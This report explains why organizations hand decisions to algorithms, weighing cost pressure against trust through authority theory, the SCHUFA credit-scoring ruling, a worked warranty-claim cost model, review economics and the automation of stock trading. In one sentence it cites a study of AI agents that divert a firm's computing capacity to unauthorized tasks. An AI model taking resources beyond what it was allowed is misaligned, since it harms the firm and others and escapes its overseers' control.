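# Why organizations hand decisions to algorithms: cost pressure and trust compared

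## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

Banks, stock exchanges, online platforms, delivery firms and public agencies now use algorithms to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, which posts to take down or whether a welfare claimant owes money back. An algorithm here means any computed procedure that produces a decision or a score, from a fixed rule to a modern AI model. Few people would call most of these systems intelligent, so it is not obvious why organizations gave them so much power. Two possible reasons are that organizations came to trust them and that human decisions cost too much.

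A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software looks up her credit record, computes the probability that she will repay, compares it with a cut-off and sends her a refusal within seconds. No employee reads the application or the score. Upstart, an American lending platform, similarly reports that more than 90% of its loans go through without any of its staff intervening. It is hard to say who decided to refuse the woman. The bank's managers chose the software and the cut-off, perhaps years ago, and statisticians at another company may have built the score, but none of them knew anything about her.

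Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, as opposed to giving advice about it. The managers have authority over the rule and can change it tomorrow, but the algorithm alone decided this woman's case.

Organizations can stop short of full delegation. If the algorithm only gives advice, a loan officer weighs its score against other factors and can decide either way. Under delegation with human review, the algorithm's decision stands unless a person steps in, before or after it takes effect. Under full delegation, nobody is assigned to step in. A single system can fall under several of these arrangements at once, because authority is granted for particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which covers research teams of people and AI systems, points out that an actor may have permission to propose or execute something without permission to approve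 or stop it. Authority also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, uses "authority" for which decisions a system may make and "autonomy" for how independently it carries them out. A program that reorders screws unsupervised would have a lot of autonomy but very little authority.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, a trade-press report on the results, says that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, about a quarter of those left critical or ambiguous decisions to human oversight, and 2% of uses were fully autonomous. These figures depend on how firms describe their own systems, and a firm can misidentify who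 or what actually makes the decision.

### Formal and real authority

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

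The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit was the kind of decision the law covers. It was less clear whether the score itself was a decision.

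The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision when the score plays a decisive part in whether the bank lends. The judges relied on a German court's finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal by the bank. They also noted that under SCHUFA's reading of the law, SCHUFA would not owe applicants a detailed explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information. The German court's finding did not include a refusal rate, and the reasoning probably would not cover a bank that often lent to people with low scores. Still, the judges were right to focus on what happens to applicants once the bank has the score, and to give little weight to who formally makes the contract.

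Economists already had words for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. They were writing about bosses and subordinates. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) have to pick one project from several that look alike at first. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal keeps the right to decide. If she knows the payoffs, she picks her own favorite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows them, she approves whatever he proposes, because a blind choice could be disastrous and his favorite is still worth something to her on average, a fraction *α* of *B*. Her expected payoff is

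*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases in which she signs and he decides, which happen with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose she gets to the bottom of one case in ten and he of nine in ten. Then his proposal settles 81% of the cases and her own judgment 10%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. Her signature is on every approval.

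The supervisor stops investigating when the gain from knowing a little more, (1 − *αe*)*B*, no longer outweighs the extra effort of finding out, so she scrutinizes a well-informed subordinate with similar aims less. If she has more subordinates to supervise, she gives each less attention and approves proposals she would have rejected had she known more. She also checks less when time is short, and then approves without looking if the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers.

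Most of this still applies when the subordinate is an algorithm. The exception is motivation, since much of Aghion and Tirole's paper concerns how to encourage initiative in people who have careers and private interests, and a scorecard has neither. The part about information is enough to explain how a loan officer with a full queue can have the right to refuse and hardly ever use it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI advisers and adds another route to the same result. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

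A signature on a form records who had the right to decide. How often that person overrules the proposal is a better guide to who does decide. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting this, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be overruled. With algorithms, the count is ambiguous for a different reason, since a reviewer who never overrules may have checked every case and agreed. It also matters whether the reviewer could inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and refuse, which *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets as the conditions for a substantive approval. Review after the fact is weaker still when decisions are expensive to undo, because a sensible principal lets stand every mistake that costs her less than undoing it would, and she counts only her own losses.

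### Trust, reliance and authority

In this report, delegation means transferring real authority over a class of decisions from people to an algorithm. An organization can rely on an algorithm without trusting it, so delegation is not necessarily a sign of trust.

Trust is the willingness to rely on an algorithm because one believes it is competent. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it a little more broadly, as the attitude that someone or something will help one achieve one's goals under uncertainty. They distinguish this attitude from the behavior of reliance, and argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than the job justifies. People also rely on things they do not much trust. *Measuring and mitigating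 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload as other influences on reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their instructors more than AI, but still used AI heavily because it was always available and they could use it without being judged.

Those students had a choice, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, observes that a person may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. The authority to require this belongs to the organization. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note that an employer may require staff to follow a system they distrust, and that staff may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to direct them. They imagine a program that recommends who should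 do which work. At first staff can question the recommendations, and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Later the firm makes the recommendations default assignments, and anyone who departs from one has to justify it. The program then has far more power over the working day, even if it hasn't improved and nobody trusts it more than before.

Much of the research on trust concerns the person operating the machine, who often had no say in whether it would be there. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley accounted for this in a 1997 classification that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes. They distinguished use, misuse (relying too much), disuse (relying too little) and abuse, by which they meant imposing automation without regard to the people it affects. A finding that users distrust a system therefore doesn't explain why their employer installed it. Because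 the employer's belief is the one relevant to delegation, "perceived competence" here means how well the delegating organization believes the algorithm decides, compared with its staff.

### Two explanations

According to the competence explanation, organizations delegate decisions to an algorithm when evidence convinces them that it is competent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) turns this idea into a policy in which an organization keeps adjusting an AI system's authority through Bayesian learning, revising its estimates as results come in. The paper proposes that organizations delegate this way but does not show that they do.

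Even in theory, better performance need not bring an algorithm more authority. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reworks Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI system finds the principal's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost, while a human employee must exert effort to find anything. The AI should have the final say if *E* is at least as large as *α*, the share of the principal's best payoff that she gets from the employee's favorite option. Below that level the employee's effort matters, and it falls as the AI improves, because the AI makes more of the choices. In the paper's simplest worked case, if the employee's aims match the principal's exactly, an AI that has the final say and finds the answer half the time leaves the principal with three-quarters of what she would have had with no AI. The model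 isolates the effect of competence very cleanly, because the algorithm is free and everyone knows how good it is.

Under the cost explanation, organizations delegate when human decisions become too expensive, too slow or too scarce for the cases at hand, or when cheaper or faster rivals put pressure on them. Park argues that current AI is attractive even when its accuracy is imperfect, because it relieves shortages of attention and expertise and makes coordination cheaper. This argument is a reason to take the cost explanation seriously, but it is not yet evidence for it. Park derives it from older theories of organization, and the paper's experiments test a different question, how far commercial models will shift their recommendations.

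The two explanations predict handovers at different times. If organizations delegate because they think the algorithm is competent, the handover should come soon after something raises their opinion of it, such as a trial comparing it with their own staff or the arrival of a much better model. If they delegate because of cost pressure, the handover should follow a jump in the number of cases, a hiring shortage, a budget cut or a rival's faster service, and the algorithm may have been available for years.

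The two explanations also make different predictions about which decisions organizations delegate first. If organizations delegate because they trust the algorithm's competence, they should start with the tasks where it most clearly outperforms people, even if only a few such decisions come up each month. Organizations under cost pressure should start with large numbers of small, similar decisions, and with decisions that nobody could make in the time available, even where an unhurried person would do somewhat better. Aghion and Tirole's analysis gives some support to both explanations, because it finds that principals give up formal authority most readily over matters that are unimportant to them and over matters on which they can trust the agent.

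The most telling of these tests may be what makes an organization take decisions back from an algorithm. If it uses the algorithm because it trusts its competence, an audit that exposes bad decisions should end the arrangement. An organization under cost pressure would be more likely to patch the system and keep using it. It would take decisions back when fines or lost customers made the errors expensive, or when human decisions became cheap again. Public statements made when a system is adopted are weaker evidence, because a firm that automates to save money also has good reason to praise the system's accuracy.

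The competence explanation requires only that an organization believe a system is accurate enough for one narrow task, not that it is intelligent. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. A lender can think this crude and still believe that it sorts good risks from bad well enough for small loans. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions in this way. It would count against the competence explanation if a bank did not much care, above some minimum, how accurate its software was. General-purpose AI models make it harder to keep intelligence and accuracy on a task separate, because a firm can use one model for many tasks without building anything special for each, and may rely on an impression of general ability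 instead of testing the model on the task in question.

Organizations that use algorithms to cut costs still need them to be minimally competent. Tossing a coin is the cheapest way to decide a loan application, but banks do not do it. A low price is a reason to adopt an algorithm only if the algorithm is adequate, and presumably most systems in use looked adequate to somebody. Evidence that adopters considered their algorithms adequate therefore does little to distinguish the cost explanation from the trust explanation. A more useful test is whether, among algorithms that are all good enough, delegation rises with further gains in perceived competence or with the price, delay and scarcity of human decisions.

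Cost pressure and trust cannot be fully separated, because accuracy affects both. A more accurate algorithm is easier to trust and makes fewer expensive mistakes. Organizations also differ in the minimum accuracy they require. A lender that loses its own money when a borrower defaults will set a higher minimum than an agency that can leave the claimant to bear the consequences of a wrong decision.

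## How the cost calculation works

The accuracy an organization demands of an algorithm depends on the cost of each decision and on who bears the harm from errors. For example, a company that handles warranty claims for household appliances could use clerks or an algorithm to decide them. A clerk's decision costs the company c_H, which covers wages, training and office space, and clerks get a fraction e_H of claims wrong. An algorithm would cost c_A per decision and err at rate e_A. An error does harm worth L on average, either to a customer whose valid claim the company refuses or to the company when it pays an invalid claim. The company bears a share s of that harm and other people bear the rest.

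Counting its share of the errors, the company pays c_H + s·L·e_H for a clerk's decision and c_A + s·L·e_A for the algorithm's. It comes out ahead by delegating when

c_H − c_A > s · L · (e_A − e_H).

The left side of the inequality is the money saved on each decision, and the right side is what the algorithm's extra errors cost the company. An algorithm that is cheaper and more accurate always satisfies the inequality, so it matters mainly for algorithms that are cheaper but less accurate.

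Suppose a clerk costs $5 per claim and gets 4% of claims wrong, an algorithm costs $0.05 per claim and gets 10% wrong, and each error does $200 of harm. Using the algorithm saves $4.95 per claim but adds six errors per hundred claims, which is an average of $12 of harm per claim. A company that bears all of this harm (s = 1) keeps its clerks. If it bears only a fifth (s = 0.2), the extra errors cost it $2.40 per claim and it switches to the algorithm, even though its managers' beliefs about accuracy haven't changed. The break-even share is $4.95 divided by $12, or about 0.41.

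The accuracy the company will require follows from the same numbers. At s = 1, the algorithm's error rate would have to be below about 6.5%. At s = 0.2, it would only have to be below about 16%, which is four times the clerks' rate. Delegating at s = 0.2 earns the company $2.55 per claim and costs everyone else $9.60.

Both explanations fit into this inequality. Perceived competence enters through e_A and e_H, since managers can only use the error rates they believe in, and cost pressure enters through the price of a decision. The two interact because s multiplies the accuracy gap. Improving accuracy by one percentage point is worth $2 a claim to the company that bears all the harm and 40 cents to the one that bears a fifth. Organizations that bear little of the harm from their errors should therefore react weakly to news about accuracy and strongly to wages.

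Several things determine s, including the direction of the mistakes. Wrongful refusals fall on customers and wrongful payments on the company, so an algorithm that errs mostly by refusing lowers s. Complaints, lost business and fines raise it. The law can raise it too, and *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to share liability when someone acts on an AI prediction and a third party suffers the damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers AI agents that divert a firm's computing capacity to unauthorized tasks. The firm has some reason to care because it loses income from the diverted capacity, but it may not count the harm its agents do to other firms.

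The five-cent figure leaves out the cost of building the system. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) spreads that fixed cost over the number of times the organization uses the system. If the algorithm cost $510,000 to build, the company with s = 0.2 would need 200,000 claims to earn it back at $2.55 each. A firm with the same clerks and the same opinion of the software, but far fewer claims, should not adopt it. The paper also adds the risks of unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation to the AI's cost, and operational errors, absence and staff turnover to the human's. In the basic version of its model, the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper after these adjustments, so a small change in costs can shift the whole task from one to the other.

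Employees make a similar calculation. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an employee chooses between doing a task and passing it to an AI system. Passing it on saves the employee effort but exposes the employer to the system's errors. The employee will pass on some tasks on which the employer loses, as long as the expected loss is smaller than the effort saved.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

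The company can decide separately for different kinds of claims. Many algorithms give a confidence score with each decision, and errors tend to be more common when the score is low. Suppose 20% of claims get low scores, and the algorithm gets 30% of those wrong but only 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is still 10%. If clerks err 4% of the time on both kinds, the company can apply the inequality to each group. On the high-score claims, the algorithm adds one error per hundred, which costs at most $2 a claim, less than the $4.95 saved. On the low-score claims, it adds 26 errors per hundred, or $52 of harm a claim.

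Even a company that bears all the harm should therefore hand four-fifths of its claims to the algorithm, although it was right to refuse when it had to hand over all of them or none. A company should stop using clerks entirely only when it bears less than about a tenth of the harm.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division on fact-checking. They asked 1,501 people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned to each statement. When the model's probability was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. When the model was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The best policy left a statement to people if the model's probability was between 33% and 69%, and otherwise used the model's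 answer. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the model alone, and the results of a second experiment with new participants closely matched the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could also search the web. The share of statements that the best policy sends to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the policy's advantage over full automation nearly disappeared. Their policies maximize accuracy and ignore the cost of people's time. If that cost were even modest, paying people to check 13.9% of the statements for so small a gain would be hard to justify unless errors were very expensive.

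The division also depends on the algorithm reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a model may be confidently incorrect, in which case its uncertainty does not flag the error. In the warranty example, four in ten of the algorithm's mistakes are in the confident group, which no clerk reviews.

### The cost of review

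The company could instead let the algorithm decide every claim and have a clerk check each decision. If checking means reading the whole file again, it costs about as much as deciding. The company would then pay $5.05 for what used to cost $5.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with professionals on tasks from their own occupations, provides some figures on how long checking takes. It models an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, and does the task personally if the draft is not good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the arithmetic. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a reviewer needs 109 minutes to check a draft. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders prefer it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or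 about 360 minutes. Although the model drafts about ninety times faster than the expert, the whole job gets only 1.12 times faster. Even if every draft were acceptable, the reviewing time would limit the gain to about 3.6 times.

Reviewing the work took 27% as long as doing it, so checking a claim that costs $5 to process would cost $1.35. Suppose the check lowers the error rate from 10% to the clerks' 4%, and the clerk redoes the six claims in a hundred that it catches, which adds 30 cents per claim. The following table gives the company's cost per claim, including its share of the harm, under all four arrangements.

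| Arrangement | s = 1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | $13.00 | $6.60 | $5.40 |
| Algorithm decides everything | $20.05 | $4.05 | $1.05 |
| Clerks decide the uncertain fifth | $10.65 | $2.97 | $1.53 |
| Algorithm decides, clerks check everything | $9.70 | $3.30 | $2.10 |

For a company that bears all the harm from mistakes, reviewing every claim is the cheapest option, provided that checking is quick and effective. If the company bears only 20% of the harm, it saves money by reviewing only the uncertain claims, and at 5% by reviewing none. A low share of the harm makes an inaccurate algorithm attractive and also makes catching its mistakes unprofitable.

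*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar rule with a formula it presents as conceptual rather than estimated from data. If each unreviewed action does expected harm h and a review costs c_r, an organization should review everything when h exceeds c_r and nothing otherwise. But if errors spread because later actions build on unchecked earlier ones, some review can be worthwhile even when h is below c_r. In the paper's example, h is a third of c_r, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

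These sums assume that a reviewer paid $1.35 in wages pays attention. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs to secure that attention. In a simplified version, the company cannot see effort, so it pays reviewers a bonus when the final decision turns out to be right. A careful check takes effort equivalent to $1 for the reviewer. If the algorithm is wrong once in ten cases, checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to justify the effort. If the algorithm is wrong once in a hundred cases, the bonus must be at least $100, and the company would have to pay it on almost every claim, which makes no sense for a five-dollar decision. Bastani and Cachon find that a rational manager may respond by delaying adoption, by choosing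 a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that rigorously monitoring an algorithm on high-consequence tasks may cost so much that people become the cheaper choice. This is most likely where outsiders cannot easily verify a result and nobody can reverse it, because the organization then needs a thorough check before it acts.

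### A rival that has already delegated

Now suppose another appliance maker has handed its claims to an algorithm and used the savings to cut its prices. The company's clerks still cost $5 and the algorithm is no more accurate than it was, so every term in the inequality is the same. But keeping the clerks has become more expensive, because the company now loses sales to the cheaper brand. Let k be the profit it loses in this way, per claim. The condition for delegating becomes

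c_H − c_A + k > s · L · (e_A − e_H).

A company that bears half the harm used to keep its clerks by a narrow margin, because switching to the algorithm would have saved it $4.95 but the extra errors would have cost it $6. It now switches once k exceeds $1.05, while a company that bears all the harm switches only once k exceeds $7.05. The size of k depends on what customers know when they buy. They can compare prices in a shop, but most of them learn how a manufacturer handles claims only after the washing machine breaks. If they knew the error rates, some would pay extra for the clerks and k would be smaller.

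Competition can lead firms to delegate too much even without a price war. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce what those workers can spend on the industry's products. Each firm keeps all of its own wage savings, but with N equal firms it bears only 1/N of the lost sales, so 1/N corresponds to s in the warranty example. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, and each replacement reduces the industry's sales by 35% of that wage. With very many competitors, firms then automate at twice the rate that would maximize their combined profits. They do so knowingly, because a firm that held back alone would give up its savings and protect demand mostly for its rivals. The effect disappears if there is only one firm or if laid-off workers fully replace their lost income, so how much it matters depends on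 how quickly they find other work.

### Economic theories of delegation

Economists usually explain delegation by information, not by the price of a decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares a boss who lets a better-informed subordinate decide with one who asks for a report and decides herself. The boss does better to delegate as long as their aims do not differ too much relative to her own uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a subordinate who wants something slightly different will distort the report, and the lost information does more damage than the slightly biased decisions he would make himself. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

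This reasoning does not transfer well to a scorecard, which has no incentive to distort its report. Managers could read the score and decide for themselves without losing any information, but doing so would take time, so the case for delegating to simple algorithms comes back to cost. Commercial AI models may be different, because the vendor's aims could conflict with the customer's. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for handing judgment to a model whose limits an outside vendor has set in training and the customer cannot change.

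Dessein's comparison also concerns decisions of degree, such as how much to spend, but many of the decisions that organizations give to algorithms are yes or no. For those, *Accept or Reject* finds that a boss with no information of her own gets the same outcome whether she keeps the formal right to decide and follows an expert's advice or delegates the decision.

Managers also seem less willing to delegate than the theory suggests. In a laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers often kept the decision and relied on messages from better-informed workers, and they did not reliably delegate more when their interests were closer to the workers' interests. When they did delegate, they restricted the workers' options more tightly where interests diverged. The workers in the experiment were people, but if managers are equally reluctant to give up control to software, the savings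 have to be larger than the inequality implies for managers to delegate.

The inequality also treats the clerks' error rate as fixed, but clerks may put in less effort as the algorithm improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling asleep at the wheel. An employer who still needs that effort may prefer a less reliable system than the best it could get. It may even choose "antagonistic AI", whose decisions the staff dislike and work harder to avoid. By contrast, the employer always wants to improve "replacement AI", which is good enough to take over the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found a modest version of the effort problem. Their participants spent about 40% less time on a statement the model rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false, but this did little harm to their accuracy, and telling them the model's probability was still worthwhile.

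Delegation that saves a company money may not make the economy much more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labor. It displaces people from the tasks it takes over, but it also lowers costs, and the resulting growth creates demand for people in other tasks. Because the second effect is proportional to the savings, they consider "so-so technologies", which are good enough to displace people but save little, more dangerous for workers than brilliant ones. Their examples include automated customer service, which replaced human representatives though people generally considered it poor. That 2019 judgment was based on reputation rather than measurement, and newer systems may do better.

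Whether a system is so-so depends partly on wages. Software that replaces a $5 decision frees much more money for other uses than the same software replacing a 50-cent decision. On the company's books, the warranty algorithm cuts the cost of a decision by 99%, but it destroys $7.05 of value per claim once the $12 of extra errors is counted. Automation is so-so in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense if its savings are small. When s is low, private savings can be large even if society gains nothing. In American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement was faster and productivity growth slower from 1987 to 2017 than in the previous four decades. Widespread so-so automation would produce that pattern, but they inferred displacement from labor's share of income and did not observe particular technologies.

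### Where the calculation breaks down

The inequality requires two error rates, and many organizations know neither. Measuring them is expensive when the difference that matters is small. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that the number of checked cases an organization needs grows with the inverse square of the gap it wants to detect, so halving the gap quadruples the number of cases. For the warranty company, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 260 checked claims to tell an error rate of 6% from one of 10%, with a one-in-twenty risk of being wrong in either direction. Telling 6% from 6.5%, which is roughly the rate at which the decision changes when s = 1, takes about 12,600 claims, or $63,000 at $5 a check. Some errors cannot be discovered however much an organization spends. A bank, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it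 refused would have repaid.

The average harm L is even harder to estimate if it comes mostly from rare disasters. Suppose 999 errors in a thousand cost $50 and one costs about $150,000, perhaps because a faulty heater that the company refused to replace sets fire to a house. The average is about $200. A company that checks a few hundred claims will almost certainly see only the $50 errors. It will then, in good faith, put the extra harm at $3 a claim instead of $12 and delegate even if it bears the whole loss.

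Averages also hide how errors cluster. Twenty clerks make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that when firms copy the same agent within and between companies, its mistakes are correlated and do not cancel out. An algorithm that misreads one kind of receipt will refuse every customer who has one, perhaps at several manufacturers on the same day.

The savings may be as uncertain as the errors. Managers who see a model finish a task ninety times faster than an expert may budget for a similar gain, then find that review and rework absorb most of it. The $4.95 figure also holds only if the company stops paying the clerks. If it keeps them on to handle appeals and correct the algorithm's mistakes, it pays for the software and most of the old payroll. Managers decide to delegate based on the saving they expect, which may never arrive.

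## Speed: algorithmic trading

In stock trading, the slowness of human decisions matters more than traders' wages. A price that was fair a second ago may be wrong now, and a trader who still offers it loses money to anyone who has noticed. Trading firms therefore had a reason to hand decisions to algorithms even where a person with time to think would have decided as well or better.

### From the floor to the matching engine

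Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most of the trading in its listed shares. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes their work, drawing on visits that began in 2003. An investor called a brokerage firm, which passed the order to its broker on the floor, who walked it over to a "specialist". The exchange assigned each company's shares to one specialist. He gathered the orders, found the price at which supply matched demand, and executed the trades at that price. When buyers or sellers were missing, he was supposed to trade with his own firm's money to keep the price from jumping. He also hinted at who else was interested ("Morgan's a seller, Merrill has an interest"), which helped brokers with large orders decide when to trade.

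Separate programs now do different parts of this work. The exchange runs a matching engine, a program that pairs buy and sell orders by a fixed rule, usually the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order. Investors use execution algorithms to buy, for example, 30,000 shares without driving up the price. The algorithm splits the order into small pieces and chooses the time, price and trading venue for each. Automated market makers have taken over the specialist's own trading. They continually offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, called the spread. Most have no duty to keep trading when prices fall. People still write the programs, set their limits and often decide what to buy, but nobody approves individual orders.

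### Why the floor gave way

In early 2001, American exchanges cut the smallest step between prices from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, studied the effects in *Securities Markets* (2005). In its sample of NYSE shares, the average spread fell from 15.39 cents to 4.18 cents. The specialist firms' combined revenue fell from $2.1 billion in 2000 to $902 million in 2004. The NYSE reported about 933 million trades in 2004, so the firms took in less than a dollar per trade. GAO cautioned that falling share prices and competition from electronic venues also hurt the firms.

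The one-cent step also changed how large investors traded. Anyone who saw a big order to buy at $10.00 could now get in front of it by bidding $10.01, risking a cent a share if the price turned. Investors responded by hiding large orders and splitting them up. At one mutual fund company, an order that might once have taken ten trades could now take 200. Few firms would pay a person to place 200 small orders. In a 2004 survey that GAO cites, more than 60% of institutional investors already used algorithms.

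The NYSE floor still had legal protection. Brokers had to send an order to the venue with the best displayed price, which was usually the NYSE, even though a specialist there could take up to 30 seconds to respond. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation NMS, which limited this protection to prices that a trader could get immediately. Brokers could now ignore a market that took longer than a second to respond, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

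Beunza and Millo conclude that the NYSE automated because regulation forced it to, not because fast, cheap matching software was available. "Forced" seems slightly too strong. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) calls the regulation an important impetus and describes it as ending the protection of manual prices. This exposed the NYSE to competitors that had been faster for years. The NYSE could have kept its auctions, but brokers would have gone elsewhere.

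The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which it phased in between October 2006 and mid-2007, according to Markets Media. Software could now execute orders of any size, while specialists were to keep holding auctions alongside it. The average small order took 10.1 seconds to execute in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. But Beunza and Millo report that the Hybrid system still needed 360 milliseconds to process an order, when competitors needed about ten. In practice, the specialists could not hold an auction while the software kept trading; "the order walks away from you," one said. From January 2005 to October 2009, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%.

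In 2008 the exchange gave the specialists algorithms of their own and mostly limited manual auctions to the open, the close and extreme price moves. One specialist pointed to his belly to show Beunza and Millo how he used to sense when to buy. His algorithm now bought whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price.

The technology existed long before the NYSE adopted it. The economist Fischer Black advocated automating the exchange in 1971, London's trading floor emptied in 1986, and the first American venue to match share orders by algorithm opened in 1996. The NYSE held out until its rivals could take its orders, which fits the cost explanation. But its members owned the exchange and many of them earned their living on the floor, so they may have been protecting their incomes. Distrust of people also played a part. Specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle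 accusations that included trading ahead of their own customers, and a matching engine that follows a fixed rule leaves no room for personal favoritism.

### Why slow quotes lose money

Suppose a share is worth $20.00, and a market maker offers to sell it for a cent more and buy it for a cent less. Ordinary customers bring in a cent a share. Then some news raises the share's value by ten cents. Until the market maker changes the offer, anyone quicker can pay $20.01 for a share worth $20.10, and the market maker loses nine cents. Let *h* be the margin in cents and *p* the fraction of shares that the market maker trades at an outdated price. The average profit per share is

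(1 − *p*)*h* − *p*(10 − *h*) = *h* − 10*p*.

With a margin of one cent, the market maker breaks even if one share in ten goes at an outdated price.

Suppose a person competes with a program, and other traders catch the person's price out of date 20% of the time and the program's 2% of the time. The person needs a margin of two cents to break even and the program needs a fifth of a cent, so customers go to the program, even if it is no better at judging what the share is worth. The program also withdraws its offer as soon as news arrives, which leaves the person trading mostly when their own price is wrong. *p* then climbs towards one, and no margin that customers would accept can cover the person's losses. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, note that traders who are better at avoiding being caught with an out-of-date price can push the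 costs onto others and even drive them out of the market.

The old minimum price step protected slow traders. When the spread could not go below 6.25 cents, nobody could undercut a margin of about 3.1 cents, which was enough to avoid an overall loss even if a trader was caught with an outdated quote 31% of the time. With a one-cent spread, the margin is half a cent, which is enough only if this happens no more than 5% of the time.

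Programs can also profit from slower programs. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange data recorded to the millisecond to show that prices that move together on a human timescale stop doing so over very short intervals. One price is then briefly out of date, and the fastest trader can profit from it. Being the fastest can be worth a great deal. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built cable that cost $300 million.

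Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so even the smallest lead wins the trade. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at a single price. The specialist's auction worked in much the same way, with a pause of up to half a minute. Some of the need for machine speed therefore comes from rules that exchanges and regulators could change, although a tenth of a second would still be too short for a person to react.

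These races are difficult to measure because ordinary market data show only the winners. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the losers were visible too. Each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had about one race per minute, and a typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

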